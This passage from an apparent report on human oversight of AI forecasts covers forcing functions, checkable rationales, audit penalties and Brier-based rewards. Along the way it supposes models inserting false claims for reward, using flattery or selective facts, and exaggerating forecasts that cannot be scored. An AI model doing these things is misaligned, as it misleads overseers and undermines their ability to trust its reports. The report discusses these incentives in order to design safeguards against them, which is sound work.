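Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well a rule would have done if it accepted the AI's answer to a puzzle when the AI's top probability was far enough above its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities. The researchers applied it to answers they had already collected, so it might do less well on new puzzles. As with the policy that consulted physicians in only one risk group, people supplied judgments and a rule determined when to use them.

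### Asking for the overseer's judgment first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make the overseer think before she can rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* tested three of them with 199 people who looked at photos of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of the meals.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. It combines the three forcing measures because they did not differ clearly from one another. The row for correct suggestions is an approximation calculated from the other rates.

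| | No AI | AI's explanation shown immediately | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing measures raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals that the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. The measures also lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, and overall accuracy hardly changed. On these figures, they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would lower accuracy by between two and three points, though they could still be worthwhile if accepting an error was especially harmful.

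In these findings, stricter measures improved decisions only when the AI was wrong. People found the system more complex with forcing measures, but they did not like it significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the findings as a trade-off in which stricter measures improve decisions but frustrate users.

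Later work with language models found a similar pattern. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had everyone answer each question before seeing a model's advice. They tested three additions: a disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left the answer implicit. These reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. In some settings, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting it.

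The disclaimer is close to the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires. If it mainly makes people more reluctant to accept any prediction, it will help when the model is poor and may do harm when the model is good.

Asking for the overseer's judgment first also leaves a record of what she thought before the AI could influence her. This record is useful even if asking first doesn't improve her final answer, and it did not detectably improve final answers in the skin disease experiments. An organisation can later use such records to count how often she switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and how often she did the reverse. But giving a judgment first takes time on every case, including the many in which she and the model would have agreed anyway.

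### Requiring claims that someone can check

The authority could also decide what a rationale has to contain. It might require the vaccination figure, its date and its source, and reject general statements such as "conditions favour an early peak". In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though most people never clicked them. If the analyst is unlikely to check, the authority can have another person or a second model check instead.

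Auditors need to check only some claims if the penalty for a false one is large enough. Suppose a false claim makes a model's forecast more likely to be accepted, raising the model's expected reward by one point. If auditors check one claim in ten at random, a penalty of more than ten points for each false claim they find outweighs that gain on average. Rewarding each checkable claim would be a mistake, because it would encourage the model to add trivial ones.

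The ruling in the Austrian credit case suggests a kind of claim that can be checked by rerunning the model. The model's rationale could include the claim that the forecast would have been 55% instead of 70% if vaccination had matched last year's level. The authority can set vaccination to that level, run the model again several times and see whether the forecast changes as claimed. If it doesn't change at all, vaccination was probably not the reason for the forecast, even if the rationale sounds sensible.

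A model could still choose only the true facts that favour its answer. Asking it for the best evidence against its forecast should help, which is the idea behind two-sided explanations and debate. The authority would still have to find out whether the resulting rationales improve its analysts' decisions.

### Grading rationales by what readers do

The most direct test of a rationale is whether it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones. An organisation could run such a test before it adopts a format:

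1. Collect past predictions whose outcomes are known, including plenty of wrong ones.
2. Show some overseers the predictions alone and others the same predictions with rationales, assigning people to the two groups at random.
3. Compare how often each group accepts right predictions (h) and wrong ones (f).
4. Keep the format if it improves discrimination, or if it raises accuracy at the AI's real error rate after allowing for the harm each kind of error does.

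A comparison of rationale formats needs to include wrong predictions. In the invented example from the start of the report, the analyst accepted the same share of correct forecasts with the polished rationale as with the checkable one, so only her response to the wrong forecasts shows which format to keep.

Such a test needs more data than most experiments in this field have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in f from 50% to 40%, an organisation needs almost 400 judgments of wrong predictions in each group. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample would have to contain nearly 4,000 judgments per group, so it makes sense to include extra wrong predictions. But overseers who see so many errors may become more suspicious and use a different acceptance threshold from the one they use at work.

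Developers could turn the same idea into a reward for individual rationales. A reader sees the prediction and states the probability that it is right, then reads the rationale and states it again. The rationale's grade is the improvement in the reader's Brier score:

grade = (first probability − outcome)² − (second probability − outcome)².

Suppose the rationale moves the reader's confidence in the prediction from 60% to 80%. It scores 0.12 if the prediction is right and −0.28 if it is wrong. If the model's own confidence is 70%, the expected score is zero, while moving the reader only to 70% would have an expected score of 0.01. Because the Brier score is proper, the expected score is always highest when the reader's confidence matches the model's.

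This reward removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't make a rationale faithful or easy to check. A model could still use flattery or an authoritative tone to move a reader to the right level of confidence. The readers also have to resemble the real overseers. If a developer saves money by using language models as readers, training will favour rationales that work on those models, and people may react differently to them.

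### When outcomes can't provide a score

All of these rewards depend on outcomes, and some outcomes come too late. The developer will have replaced the model many times before anyone can score a ten-year forecast, and an old model's record may be a poor guide to its successor.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to evaluate even when the outcome comes quickly. Suppose a severe outbreak has a 1% chance each year. A forecaster who always says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% has an expected score of 0.0100. Their scores wouldn't reliably distinguish them over any realistic number of years, although only the first gives the authority any reason to prepare. Scoring by the logarithm of the stated probability gives the second forecaster an infinite penalty, but only after an outbreak happens.

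In other cases, the decision affects the outcome. Suppose the authority runs a vaccination campaign whenever the model forecasts more than a 50% chance of an early peak, and the campaign cuts the real chance from 70% to 40%. Any forecast above 50% triggers the campaign and lowers the chance to 40%, while any other forecast leaves it at 70%, so no single number the model reports can be right.

The authority can ask for two forecasts instead, one with a campaign and one without. But it can score only the forecast for the choice it makes. If it always runs a campaign when the model predicts disaster without one, it can never penalize the model for exaggerating that disaster. Lenders have a similar problem, because they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

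A lender could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally reject and score the model's predictions on those. A funder could do the same with project proposals. This costs money, because many of these loans and projects will fail, but it is the only direct way to find out how often a persuasive case for rejection was wrong. Withholding a vaccination campaign at random would be much harder to justify.

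When the organisation can't get a score, it has to judge the rationale by its contents and again risks rewarding rhetoric. The authority can limit that risk by checking the facts in the rationale and scoring the model's weekly forecasts of admissions, though those scores might be a poor guide to how well the model can predict a peak two months away.
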